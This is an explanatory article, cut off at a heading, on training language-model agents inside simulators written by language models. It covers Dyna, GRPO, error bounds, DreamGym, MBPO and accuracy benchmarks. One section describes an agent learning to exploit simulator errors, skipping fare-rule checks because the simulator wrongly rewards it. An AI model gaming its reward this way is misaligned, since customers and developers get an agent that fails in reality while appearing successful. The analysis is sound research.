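# Training language-model agents in environments simulated by language models

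## How an agent is trained inside a language model's simulation

A language-model agent is a language model that acts over several steps. It calls tools, clicks on web pages, types commands or talks to a user, and each reply affects what it does next. Developers improve such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times and an algorithm makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent normally makes these attempts on a real website or terminal, or on a working copy of one. In simulated training, a second language model, the simulator, reads what the agent has just done and writes the text that the website, terminal or person would have sent back.

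Language-based simulation has grown rapidly since 2025, according to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The underlying idea goes back at least to 1990, when the computer scientist Richard Sutton described Dyna, an architecture that learns partly from real experience and partly from experience generated by a model of the world. Current methods still train agents on generated experience, but often without any real experience.

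### The parts of the loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a shopping site, a terminal, or a chat with a customer. An action is one move, such as a search query or a shell command, and an observation is the text the environment returns. The reward is a number that scores how well the agent did, often a single 1 or 0 at the end. A rollout is one complete sequence of actions and observations on a task.

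The agent never sees the environment whole. An airline's booking system holds thousands of records, and the agent learns about them only through the replies to its own queries. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, therefore model the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, which consists of a hidden state, rules for how actions change that state and what reward they earn, and a rule for what the agent gets to see. Because the state is hidden, the agent has to choose on the basis of the history $h_t$, everything it has seen and done up to step $t$. Its policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ gives the probability of each possible action after that history. In a language-model agent the policy sits in the model's weights, and an action is a string of tokens, the word fragments that the model produces one at a time. Training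 looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k r_k\right],$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A world model is any model that predicts what follows from an action in a given state, and a simulator is a world model that generates training experience. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a simulator from the Chinese company Alibaba, writes its job as a single prediction. In slightly simplified notation,

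$$\hat{o}_{t+1}=f_\theta(c,\,h_t,\,a_t).$$

Here $c$ is a standing prompt that describes the environment, $h_t$ is the history, $a_t$ is the agent's latest action, $f_\theta$ is a language model with weights $\theta$, and $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ is the predicted next observation. The hidden state does not appear in the formula. A real booking system looks up a record, but the simulator predicts the result using only its input text and whatever its weights encode about how booking systems behave.

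### One training step on an airline task

Suppose a customer contacts an airline about a reservation, and the help-desk agent needs her account details. The agent calls the tool `get_user_details` with the user ID `nina_cho_7712`. The call would ordinarily go to a database, but in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025), a language model answers it instead. This simulator's prompt contains the tool specifications, the required reply format, the interaction so far, and one sample dialogue.

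In the published example, the sample dialogue contains no call to `get_user_details`, so the simulator has nothing to copy. It first reasons through the problem, noting the gap, gathering what the reservation details already establish, and choosing plausible data for the remaining fields. It then writes the reply exactly as the tool would format it: an email address, a street address in New York, a date of birth in March 1990, a credit card, a "regular" membership and one reservation number. This customer record exists only in the transcript, but from this turn on, later replies have to agree with it. Similarly, if the agent cancels the reservation on turn five, the transcript is still the only record of the cancellation when the simulator reaches turn nine.

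The exchange continues until the agent finishes or reaches a limit, which Li, Inan and colleagues set at 40 rounds. The same model that simulated the environment, in their case OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, then reads the whole rollout and judges whether the agent completed the task. The agent receives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

A lone grade says little about which way to change the policy, since a 1 on an easy task may be nothing special. The algorithm that Li, Inan and colleagues use, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), deals with this by running the same task several times, sixteen in their configuration, and comparing the rollouts with one another. If $G$ rollouts earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

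$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If four of the sixteen rollouts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one succeeded, its advantage would be about +3.87, because a success gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer. If all sixteen succeed or all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task in that round.

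The update then raises the probability of the tokens that the agent produced in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those it produced in rollouts with a negative one. Li, Jin and colleagues explain that GRPO also limits how far any single update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to estimate the expected return and uses that estimate as its standard of comparison. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the memory and computation that the second network would need. The agent then attempts new tasks with its updated weights, and the cycle repeats.

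GRPO needs only rollouts and rewards, and it works the same way whether a database or a language model supplied them, so a simulator can be added to an existing training program with little change. The simulator does change what the policy is trained to maximize. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) trains agents that write solutions to research tasks. Because running each solution is slow, a language model with the same backbone as the agent predicts the outcome of the run, and the training program takes an estimated score $\hat{r}$ from the prediction. The policy is then trained to maximize expected $\hat{r}$ instead of expected $r$. In the airline case, a rollout that o4-mini wrongly marks as a success gets the same +1.73 as one it marks correctly.

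### Dyna

Sutton set out Dyna in several papers, including *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* (1990) and *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991). His *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* gives the fullest short account of the loop. On each pass, the system decides whether the next experience will be real or hypothetical. It picks a state (the current one, if the experience is real) and an action, then obtains the next state and the reward from either the world or its world model. After a real experience, it also corrects the world model. It then updates its value estimates, using the same method for real and hypothetical experience.

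One version, Dyna-Q, keeps an estimate $Q(x,a)$ of how much reward will eventually follow from taking action $a$ in state $x$. After a step that leads to state $y$ with reward $r$, the estimate moves towards what the step suggests:

$$Q(x,a)\leftarrow Q(x,a)+\beta\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(y,a')-Q(x,a)\right].$$

The learning rate $\beta$ fixes how far it moves. With $\beta=1$ the new estimate simply replaces the old one.

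A two-step chain shows what the world model contributes. State A leads to state B, and B leads to a goal that gives a reward of 1. Each state offers only one action, so the agent needs only one value per state. Both values start at 0, the learning rate is 1, and the discount is 0.9. In the first real episode, the agent moves from A to B and receives no reward. B is still worth 0, so A stays at 0. The agent then moves from B to the goal and receives 1, so B rises to 1. The episode ends with A still at 0, and a learner without a model would have to pass through A again to update it. Dyna's world model has recorded that A leads to B, so one simulated step from A raises its value to $0+0.9\times 1=0.9$ without another real step. In a longer chain, the model avoids more real episodes, because without it each episode carries the effect of the reward back by only one state.

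Dyna chooses each action from what it has already learned, without doing any of this computation at that moment. In the words of Sutton's 1991 abstract, "no planning intervenes between perception and action". *Meta-Gradient Search Control* (Burega, Martin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which uses its model while choosing a move. Dyna's approach is usually called background planning, and AlphaGo's is called decision-time planning.

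### How current practice departs from Dyna

Dyna's world model starts with little information about the environment and learns from the agent's own steps. The simulator in the airline example is a separate commercial model with frozen weights, so the agent's training doesn't change them. Its information about airlines comes from pretraining, the earlier phase in which it learned to predict large amounts of text, supplemented by the tool specifications and sample dialogue in its prompt. Other simulators are specially trained first. The Qwen Team trained theirs on more than ten million recorded interactions with real environments in seven domains. Such a simulator learns from real experience before the agent's training begins, and most of that experience comes from other agents.

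An agent may train without taking any steps in the real environment. Li, Wang and colleagues tabulate which methods need that environment, and most of those that use a language model as the training environment, including DreamGym and the system behind the airline example, do not. This removes a safeguard built into Dyna, where if the model is wrong about a transition, the next real visit to that state corrects it. With a frozen simulator and no real steps, an error persists throughout training, and the agent adapts to it as readily as to correct transitions.

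*DynaWeb* (2026) stays closer to the original Dyna. It trains a dedicated world model of web pages, has the agent generate imagined rollouts in it, and mixes these with real trajectories. Li, Wang and colleagues class it among the methods in which simulator and agent develop together. But the agent still does not interact with the live web, and the real trajectories are recordings of an expert's behaviour, whereas Dyna would use the learner's own.

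Language-model simulators also differ from Dyna in that they usually produce whole rollouts, from the opening request to the final grade. Holland, Talvitie and Bowling (2018), in *The Effect of Planning Shape on Dyna-style Planning in High-dimensional State Spaces*, describe the typical form of Dyna as one-step predictions that start from states the agent has already visited. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so it would credit the move from A to B after a single successful episode, provided some other rollout in the group had failed. Dyna's saving in the A–B–goal chain therefore does not carry over. Instead, a simulator lets a GRPO-trained agent make attempts that it could not otherwise have made.

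### What a simulator can stand in for

The airline simulator wrote tool responses, which are the easiest case to picture. The agent makes a call and gets back a record, a file or an error message. The seven domains of *Qwen-AgentWorld* also include web search, where the simulator writes the list of results and the text of the pages behind it, and the terminal, where it predicts what a command would print. Web pages, phone screens and desktops are harder to simulate because they are visual. The Qwen Team represents them as text, chiefly as accessibility trees, the structured outlines of buttons, links and fields that screen readers use. An outline can be thousands of tokens long, but a click changes only a few elements, so the simulator in *DynaWeb* describes only what changed, and the program rebuilds the next page from that description.

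A user simulator plays the human side of a conversation. Li, Wang and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of training because they see people as unpredictable, guided by their own preferences and often unlikely to say everything they want. A customer's next sentence has no single correct version, unlike the output of a terminal command.

Tasks and rewards can come from a language model too. DreamGym adds a generator that proposes new tasks during training. The reward may be a verdict on the finished rollout, as with o4-mini, or a predicted score, as in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, where the simulator's prediction replaces running the finished solution. Developers combine these parts freely. For example, τ²-Bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, is only partly simulated, because it pairs a simulated customer with airline and shop systems that run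 as ordinary software.

### Simulators and executable environments

A language model can also supply an environment by writing a program. Li, Wang and colleagues distinguish simulators, in which a language model computes the transition from one state to the next at every turn, from executable environments, in which code computes it. If a language model wrote that code, it did so before the agent began interacting with the environment.

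Despite its title, *Agent World Model*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trains agents in environments that run as code. Its pipeline generates 1,000 small applications, including a shop, a bank and a hospital scheduler, each with a working database and a set of tools. If the agent cancels an order, the database changes and the change persists. The same query in the same state returns the same answer. The reward doesn't depend on a model's reading of the transcript, because a program can check the database to see whether the order is gone. A language model simulating the application guarantees none of this, and may restore a cancelled order several turns later.

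Environments written in code have limits too. *EnvACE* (2026) notes that fixed executable environments are costly to build and scale. Li, Wang and colleagues add that the approach suits domains whose rules someone can write down, such as games, tool interfaces and databases. It is harder to write a program that reproduces the web's many unusual sites or a customer who changes her mind. Some systems also combine code with a language model's simulation. In Code2World, which Li, Wang and colleagues classify as code, a model writes new HTML for the next screen after every action, and a renderer displays it. The language model still determines what each click leads to, so for an agent in training, Code2World has the weaknesses of a language-model simulator.

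### Why developers simulate

GRPO compares sixteen attempts at one task, and the comparison is fair only if all sixteen start from the same state. A live system does not return to that state after each attempt. On a real booking site, the first successful attempt takes the seat, so it is no longer available to the second. Li, Jin and colleagues call real environments "inherently irreproducible", say this makes failures in them very expensive, and also raise concerns about safety and private data. A simulator can restart from the same prompt as often as training requires.

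Some actions also can't be undone, such as making a payment, deleting a file or messaging a customer, and an agent early in training will make thousands of mistakes with them. The plain-language summary of *Agent World Model* mentions banking websites and hospital records as systems that are too expensive and risky for an unfinished agent to practise on.

These are good reasons to avoid real systems, but they equally support using executable environments, which *Agent World Model* offers for that purpose. The case for a language-model simulator therefore needs a further argument. Li, Inan and colleagues argue that a simulator takes less engineering effort, since every coded environment needs its own tools, interfaces and reward functions, while a simulator needs a prompt and a specification. This argument is somewhat weaker when language models also write the code. It still holds for the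 systems that the Qwen Team has in mind, which are proprietary or have no public implementation, so developers cannot run them and have little to copy.

Simulation may not save money. The airline set-up runs sixteen rollouts of up to 40 rounds each, so it can call o4-mini up to 640 times for a single task before it assigns any reward. A real database would answer the same queries for almost nothing, although running a browser or a virtual machine for every rollout would not be cheap. The Qwen Team states that its purpose is "Not for Cost Reduction".

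The main argument for the Qwen simulator is that it gives engineers control over the environment. Its prompt has a slot for instructions about how the environment should behave in a particular rollout. One example describes a computer with only 2 GB of free disk space. When the agent installs a large software library, the download must reach 100 per cent, the unpacking must then fail with a "no space left" error, and a later disk check must show that the temporary folder is full. Another instruction makes the simulator return partial results, so the agent has to take extra steps to find the rest. An engineer could set up either situation on a real machine with some work, but the simulator needs only a few sentences of instructions, which can describe a different fault for the next rollout.

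## What theory predicts about moving from a simulator to the real environment

An agent that succeeds on 80 per cent of its tasks in a simulator may do better or worse in the real environment. The simulator's error at each step and the length of the task together limit the gap between the two success rates. This limit applies to a fixed policy, but training changes the policy. Much of the older research on Dyna-style learning is about what happens when a policy changes in response to a model's mistakes.

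### How errors accumulate over a task

After any history and action, the real environment and the simulator each assign a probability to every possible reply. The total variation between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of replies. For example, if a booking tool replies "sold out" 30 per cent of the time in the real environment and 31 per cent of the time in the simulator, and "available" otherwise, the total variation is 0.01.

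Let the total variation be at most $e$ at every step of a task with $T$ steps. The return lies between 0 and 1, and the grader scores every transcript correctly. Now imagine the same agent running in both environments side by side, with the random draws matched as closely as the probabilities allow. While the two transcripts are identical, the next replies agree with probability at least $1-e$. The transcripts are therefore still identical after $T$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^T$. Identical transcripts earn the same return, and different ones earn returns at most 1 apart, so

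$$\left|J_{\text{real}}(\pi)-J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\right|\le 1-(1-e)^T.$$

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses the same reasoning to tighten a standard bound on how much a model's errors can affect estimates of return. The limit in percentage points of success is as follows.

| Steps | One policy, $e=0.01$ | Two policies compared, $e=0.01$ | One policy, $e=0.001$ | Two policies compared, $e=0.001$ |
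|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 19.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 33.1 | 66.2 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 50 | 39.5 | 79.0 | 4.9 | 9.8 |

Training depends on comparing policies, and the error bound doubles for a comparison because the simulator might overstate one policy's success and understate the other's. On a 10-step task with $e=0.01$, a new policy has to beat the old one by more than 19.1 percentage points in the simulator before the bound guarantees any real improvement. Lobel and Parr similarly derive that the policy that performs best in the simulator falls short of the best policy in the real environment by at most twice the bound for a single policy.

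On some tasks, the gap between simulated and real performance reaches the theoretical limit for a single policy. Suppose a real tool fails beyond recovery on 1 per cent of calls and the simulator never reproduces the failure. An agent that always succeeds on simulated 50-step tasks, with one call per step, will succeed on only 60.5 per cent of real ones. Most gaps should be smaller, because agents can retry after an error and many errors don't affect the outcome.

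If the grader's expected grade for a transcript can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon_R$, the limit rises to $1-(1-\varepsilon_R)(1-e)^T$. A grading error of 0.05 raises the 10-step figure from 9.6 to 14.1 points.

The result also depends heavily on which replies count as the same. In the airline example, o4-mini invented a customer's street address and date of birth. A real database would hold one record for that customer, and the simulator would almost never reproduce it word for word. If replies were compared by their exact text, the total variation would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless. The bound is informative only if replies that lead to the same later actions and outcome count as equivalent.

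### DreamGym's theorem

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, the paper that introduced DreamGym, prove a bound for a single training update. They represent both environments as simplified text. A shopping page, for example, becomes a clean list of its elements without the HTML. If the update changes the policy from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the real improvement is at least

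$$G-P-2\Delta,$$

where $G$ is the simulated gain, $P$ is the trust-region penalty and $\Delta$ is the simulator error for one policy:

$$G=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[A^{\pi}_{\text{sim}}(s,a)\right]}{1-\gamma},\qquad P=\frac{4\gamma\,\delta\,V_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad \Delta=\frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon_P\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the simulated gain, $A^{\pi}_{\text{sim}}(s,a)$ is the extra return that action $a$ brings in the simulator compared with the old policy's average from state $s$. The expectation is over states from the old policy's rollouts and actions from the new policy. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective task length, which is 10 steps at a discount of 0.9 and 100 steps at 0.99.

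The trust-region penalty accounts for the new policy visiting different states from the old one. Here $\delta$ limits how far the action probabilities may move in any state, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $V_{\max}=R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is the largest possible return. The penalty applies even with a perfect simulator, and it can exceed the largest possible return. With a maximum reward of 1 and $\delta=0.001$, the penalty is 3.6 at discount 0.9, where the largest possible return is 10, but 3,960 at discount 0.99, where the largest possible return is 100. PPO and GRPO also enforce the limit only through a soft penalty, which discourages large changes but doesn't rule them out in every state.

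In the simulator error $\Delta$, $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest error in reward and $\varepsilon_P$ is the largest total variation distance between the simulated and real next-state distributions. The bound subtracts $\Delta$ twice because it compares two policies. With a maximum reward of 1, no reward error and $\varepsilon_P=0.01$, $\Delta$ is 1.8 at discount 0.9, where the maximum return is 10. At discount 0.99, $\Delta$ is 198, which exceeds the maximum return of 100, so the bound is uninformative.

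These figures are large partly because the algebra is loose. The standard lemma gives figures half as large, 0.9 and 99, but it still counts a full new error at every step, even where the two environments have already diverged. Over a long task, the errors it counts can add up to a probability greater than 1. Lobel and Parr count new errors only on the part of the probability where the environments still agree, which lowers the figures to 0.83 out of 10 and 49.7 out of 100. When comparing two policies at discount 0.99, however, the bound is still 99.5 out of 100, so even the tighter proof guarantees little for long tasks.

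DreamGym's tasks are easier than the theorem assumes. The simulator gives a reward of 1 only at the end of a successful rollout, so the return never exceeds 1, and a rollout often has about ten steps. The fixed-length bound suits these tasks better. At $e=0.01$, it allows an error of up to 19.1 percentage points in a comparison, which is wide but informative.

It is unclear whether DreamGym's error is close to 0.01. Both errors in the theorem are worst cases over all states and actions. If the simulator is always wrong after one particular click on one page, $\varepsilon_P$ is 1, however accurate the simulator is elsewhere. Chen and colleagues write that both errors can be "very small" even with minimal training data, but they do not estimate either. To check the simulator directly, they had GPT-4o rate 100 sampled trajectories from 0 to 2 for consistency, diversity, informativeness and hallucination.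 These ratings cannot be converted into a total variation, and a sample cannot establish the worst case over every page and click. The theorem therefore gives no numerical guarantee for the agents in the paper, and the evidence for DreamGym comes from its training experiments.

### What optimisation does to simulator errors

Developers can measure a simulator's average error on a sample of rollouts, but that average depends on the policy that produced the sample, and training changes the policy.

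Suppose an airline agent can handle a cancellation in two ways. If it checks the fare rules first, it succeeds 80 per cent of the time in both the simulator and the real environment. If it cancels immediately, it succeeds 40 per cent of the time in reality but 90 per cent of the time in the simulator, which rarely enforces the rules. Before training, the agent skips the check on 5 per cent of tasks. Its overall success rate is 80.5 per cent in the simulator and 78 per cent in reality, so a test would find a gap of only 2.5 points. Training in the simulator then makes the agent skip the check more often, because doing so scores better there. Once the agent always skips it, simulated success is 90 per cent and real success is 40 per cent. The gap has grown to 50 points with no change in the simulator, and nothing will correct it unless training also includes steps in the real environment, as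 it does in Dyna.

If the simulator wrongly rejects a sound method, the agent learns to avoid that method and rarely meets the error again. The agent loses a useful option, but its simulated score isn't inflated. Training therefore tends to concentrate the policy on states where the simulator is wrong in the agent's favour, so exploitation is a theoretical concern even when the simulator's average error is low. An average measured before training mostly misses this exploitation, though a worst-case bound already allows for it.

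Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, put this shift into a formula. Their algorithm, Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), trains simulated robots partly on transitions from a learned model of their movement. They write $\varepsilon_m$ for the model's average error under the policy that collected its training data, and $\varepsilon_\pi$ for the total variation between that policy and the current one. The allowance for error is

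$$C=\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}(\varepsilon_m+2\varepsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{4R_{\max}\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount of 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 and a model error of 0.01, the allowance for an unchanged policy is 1.8, out of a maximum return of 10. If the policy changes by 0.01, the allowance rises to 5.8. The formula assumes worst-case model error on unfamiliar behaviour, so it probably overstates the effect of a small change.

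### Short rollouts and learned values

MBPO limits the effect of model errors by keeping simulated rollouts short. Each rollout starts from a state the agent has visited in the real environment and continues for $k$ steps. Janner and colleagues' first bound for such rollouts was best at $k = 0$, so theory alone did not justify using the model at all. They then measured how the model's error grew as the policy moved away from the training data, and found that it grew more slowly for models trained on more data. A revised bound that uses the error under the current policy can favour a positive $k$ when that error is low enough.

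Experiments with MBPO supported short rollouts. On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free method did after 3 million. On a one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15, although single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. The experiments also showed that policies do not always exploit the model's errors. On the hopping task, returns under the model were highly correlated with real returns, and across the other tasks the model tended to underestimate real returns. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) develops the idea of limiting rollouts by ending them before they leave a chosen set of states, so its guarantee only has to account for the worst case within that set.

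Language-model simulators usually generate the whole task instead. To copy MBPO, a developer would need real states to start from, perhaps taken from recorded transcripts. Stopping after a few steps would also leave the rollout without a final grade, so the algorithm would need to estimate the remaining reward, which PPO learns to do but GRPO does not.

Learned value estimates can be wrong for states that the model predicts but the agent never reaches, because no real experience corrects them. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with BorderWorld, a grid surrounded by cells that the agent can never enter. A neural network learns that moving west normally shifts the agent one cell to the left, and wrongly applies this at the western edge, so it predicts a move into a border cell.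 Since the agent never goes there, that cell's value depends on how the network was initialised and how it generalises.

Suppose the border cell starts with a value of 1, the discount is 0.9, and the goal, worth 1, is five moves away. Walking to the goal is worth $0.9^4$, about 0.66. Dyna's update gives the move into the wall a value of 0.9, so the agent prefers the wall, even though the model misplaced the agent by only one cell and predicted the immediate reward correctly. Aminmansour and colleagues call the border cell's value hallucinated, and found that their new method, which never updates a real state towards the value of a simulated one, was more robust than three other forms of Dyna.

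This failure applies more to language-model agents trained with PPO than to those trained with GRPO. Unlike the border cells, simulated states do receive value updates in PPO, but only from simulated rewards. GRPO uses the grade of the finished rollout instead of a learned value estimate, so it has no hallucinated values. Wrong replies and wrong grades can still affect it, as the cancellation example shows.

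### When generated experience helps

van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, asked what a learned model adds to experience replay, which stores real transitions and trains on them repeatedly. If a model perfectly matches the stored data and the algorithm queries it only about those transitions, its output is the same as replay. An imperfect model used this way should do no better. In their comparison on 26 Atari games, a replay-based agent beat the model-based agent SimPLe on 17, using 3.2 million replayed samples against SimPLe's 15.2 million generated ones. They also proved that one common way of combining stored states with model predictions can make value estimates diverge, even though uniform replay of whole episodes is stable under the same update. Updates based on complete returns, which GRPO's resemble, avoid the divergence.

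The argument against learned models is weaker for language-model simulators. SimPLe's model learned from the same games as its agent, so it had no outside source of information. A language model has learned about airlines and websites from text outside the agent's own records. It can also respond to actions that nobody has recorded, which replay cannot do, but this helps only if the responses are right.

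Extra experience from a simulator may not help training even when the simulator predicts each step correctly. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) tested MBPO on two sets of robot-control tasks that run on the same physics engine. MBPO matched or beat its model-free base algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, on six tasks from OpenAI Gym. On fifteen tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, it generally did worse, and on several it never improved on a random policy. They then replaced the learned model with the exact simulator on six of the Control Suite tasks. This helped where MBPO had failed completely, but on four of the six it still did not learn more efficiently than Soft Actor-Critic.

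The judgment that this gap was fundamental proved too pessimistic. In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) traced much of the gap to two details of how the model learned. First, the model predicted the next state and the reward together, and the difference in scale between them kept it from learning the reward properly, so its predicted rewards stayed near zero even where the real ones were much higher. Second, the model predicted the change in state instead of the next state itself, which made its predictions unreliable on these tasks. With both details corrected, MBPO beat the base algorithm on five of seven tasks where it had previously failed. The two exceptions were hopping tasks, and MBPO had also fallen short of the base algorithm on hopping when it used the exact simulator.

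A language-model simulator could have a similar imbalance. A web page may contain thousands of tokens, while a single line determines whether a purchase succeeded. The simulator could have good average accuracy over the page and still get that line wrong.

The Atari experiments of Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, come closest to current practice with frozen simulators. The researchers reproduced five Dyna-style agents, froze each agent's final world model, and trained a new policy from scratch inside it. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the agent DIAMOND had scored 19.7, but the new policy scored −9.6. For STORM, the score fell from 18.7 to −21. For each of the four agents tested across 26 Atari games, the new policies did worse than the original agent in at least 22.

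One explanation is that these models only need to be useful near the current policy, because new real experience keeps correcting them. When Lu and colleagues froze the models partway through training to test this, two agents clearly got worse, one showed a weaker effect, one did not get worse, and the last showed no consistent pattern. Continued correction explains only part of the gap. The results come from one training run per agent and from models far smaller than a modern language model, so they are not a forecast for simulators like DreamGym. They do show that a model can help train a strong agent even if it cannot replace the real environment.

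### Whether a useful simulator has to be realistic

Chen and colleagues argue that training data should be diverse, informative and causally grounded enough to teach the task, but that the environment does not need to be perfectly realistic. Suppose, for example, that a grader marks a random half of all successful rollouts as failures. A policy with a real success rate of 80 per cent scores 40 per cent in training, and a policy with a real rate of 60 per cent scores 30 per cent. Both scores are half the real rates, but the better policy still scores higher, so the errors make training noisier without favouring the wrong policy.

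Here the simulator must rank policies in the same order as the real environment does. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call a model "performance-resembling" if, for every pair of policies in a given set, the one that does at least as well in the model also does at least as well in the real environment. This is harder to achieve for larger sets, because each new policy adds comparisons that the model has to get right. The airline simulator might correctly rank every agent that checks the fare rules but misrank one that skips them. Training can reach many policies that nobody has evaluated, so ranking a few existing agents correctly is weak evidence that the simulator will rank the next one correctly.

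DreamGym's theorem does not establish that preserving the order is enough. Chen and colleagues interpret it as showing that reward accuracy and "domain consistency" matter, while strict measures of fidelity do not. But their measure of consistency, $\varepsilon_P$, is itself a strict measure of fidelity, because it compares the full probability distributions of the next state, although the states are simplified pages. The theorem's conditions are sufficient for improvement in the real environment, but a simulator can violate them and still be useful, as the unreliable grader does.

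The argument that a simulator can be useful without being realistic is strongest for simplified text. Removing HTML tags from a page does no harm if no useful action depends on them, but removing a notice that a fare is non-refundable could make the right action impossible to learn, however accurately the simulator predicts the rest of the page. For the argument to hold, the simplified text has to keep every detail on which success depends, and the simulator has to score better policies above worse ones throughout the range that training can reach. Developers can test the second condition by running successive versions of the agent in the real environment. If simulated success keeps rising while real success falls, the simulator no longer ranks the policies correctly.

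## Measurements of how accurately language models simulate environments

The gap between simulated and real performance depends on the simulator's error at each step. To measure this error, researchers have a language model predict the results of actions whose real results they have recorded, then compare the predictions with the recorded results. Published scores range from almost zero to over 99 per cent, partly because the tests use different tasks.

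### Right replies with wrong states

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading language models on 400 tool calls from 167 executable environments, such as a mobile login system. For each call, the model received the environment's complete stored data, the call and the tool's code. It predicted the tool's reply and every change to the stored data. Because the environments run as code, the researchers could execute each call to get the correct answer.

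Each prediction receives two scores. It passes Feedback Match if the predicted reply is identical to the real one. It passes Config Match if applying the predicted changes produces exactly the real stored data.

A model can predict a tool's reply correctly but get the resulting state wrong, as happened with `verify_otp`, a call that checks a one-time passcode. The real tool updates five fields, including whether the user is verified, whether the code has been used, and the time of the check. Six of the seven models predicted the reply correctly, but none predicted the state correctly. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 got three fields right but missed the user's verified status and one other field. An agent in such a simulation would read a correct reply while the user's stored verification status was wrong.

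The seven models predicted the state correctly on 99 to 100 per cent of the 100 calls that should leave the data unchanged, but on only 10 to 23 per cent of the 300 calls that should change it. The first result is weak evidence of skill, because a model that always predicted "no change" would score 100 per cent on those 100 calls and 25 per cent on the whole test. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, scored 42.3 per cent overall.

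Errors like the one on `verify_otp` are silent, meaning that the agent receives a correct reply although the state is wrong. Liu and colleagues report that 50 to 64 per cent of the state errors on updates of three or more fields were silent for DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their breakdown by number of fields implies somewhat higher shares, about 60 per cent or more for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 made fewer silent errors, largely because they often returned a bare message without the surrounding data structure, which failed the exact comparison of replies.

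A silent error matters once something later depends on the wrong field. If a program grades the rollout by checking the final data, an agent that did everything right can fail. In a simulator without a database, the equivalent error is a reply that contradicts an earlier one. For example, the simulator might refuse a request because the user is "unverified" after an earlier reply said otherwise.

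Some errors arise because a model outputs what is generally plausible instead of what the code in its prompt would produce. When a call returned a piece of rented equipment, four models gave the item the same plausible status, which appears nowhere in the tool's code. Another call submitted three valid wildlife sightings, and four models rejected all of them. Three models' outputs described the latitudes as invalid, and the fourth's described the sightings as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart.

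Accuracy generally falls as a call changes more fields. On a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes, the models got 53 to 81 per cent of states right when one field changed, 22 to 39 per cent when two did, and 1 to 6 per cent when five did. Accuracy rose again, to between 6 and 24 per cent, when seven fields changed. The pattern of the changes also matters. One call in the original test blocked ten consecutive dates in a calendar, and all six models that Liu and colleagues examined on it were right, since the ten changes differ only in the date.

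These results come from models that answered without extended reasoning. With reasoning switched on, state accuracy on calls that change the state was 19 to 25 per cent, so most of the errors remained. DeepSeek-V3.2's state accuracy rose the most, from 10 to 19 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved more on replies (from 12 to 61 per cent) than on states (from 17 to 20 per cent).

Exact matching makes the test strict. On `verify_otp`, Qwen3.5 identified all five fields but failed because its timestamp was 34 seconds off, an error that a model could avoid only by luck. Values that depend on the moment of execution appear in 23 to 28 per cent of the failures on updates of three or more fields, so they cannot account for most of those failures. GPT-5.4 got 19 per cent of those updates right, and counting every failure that involves such a value as correct would raise this to about 42 per cent.

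Some groups in the original test are also very small, with 20 failed calls in total and as few as four calls for some numbers of changes. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model that scored 45.3 per cent, higher than all seven leading models, and used it to help build new environments. They did not train an agent in any of the simulators.

### Scores from a language-model judge

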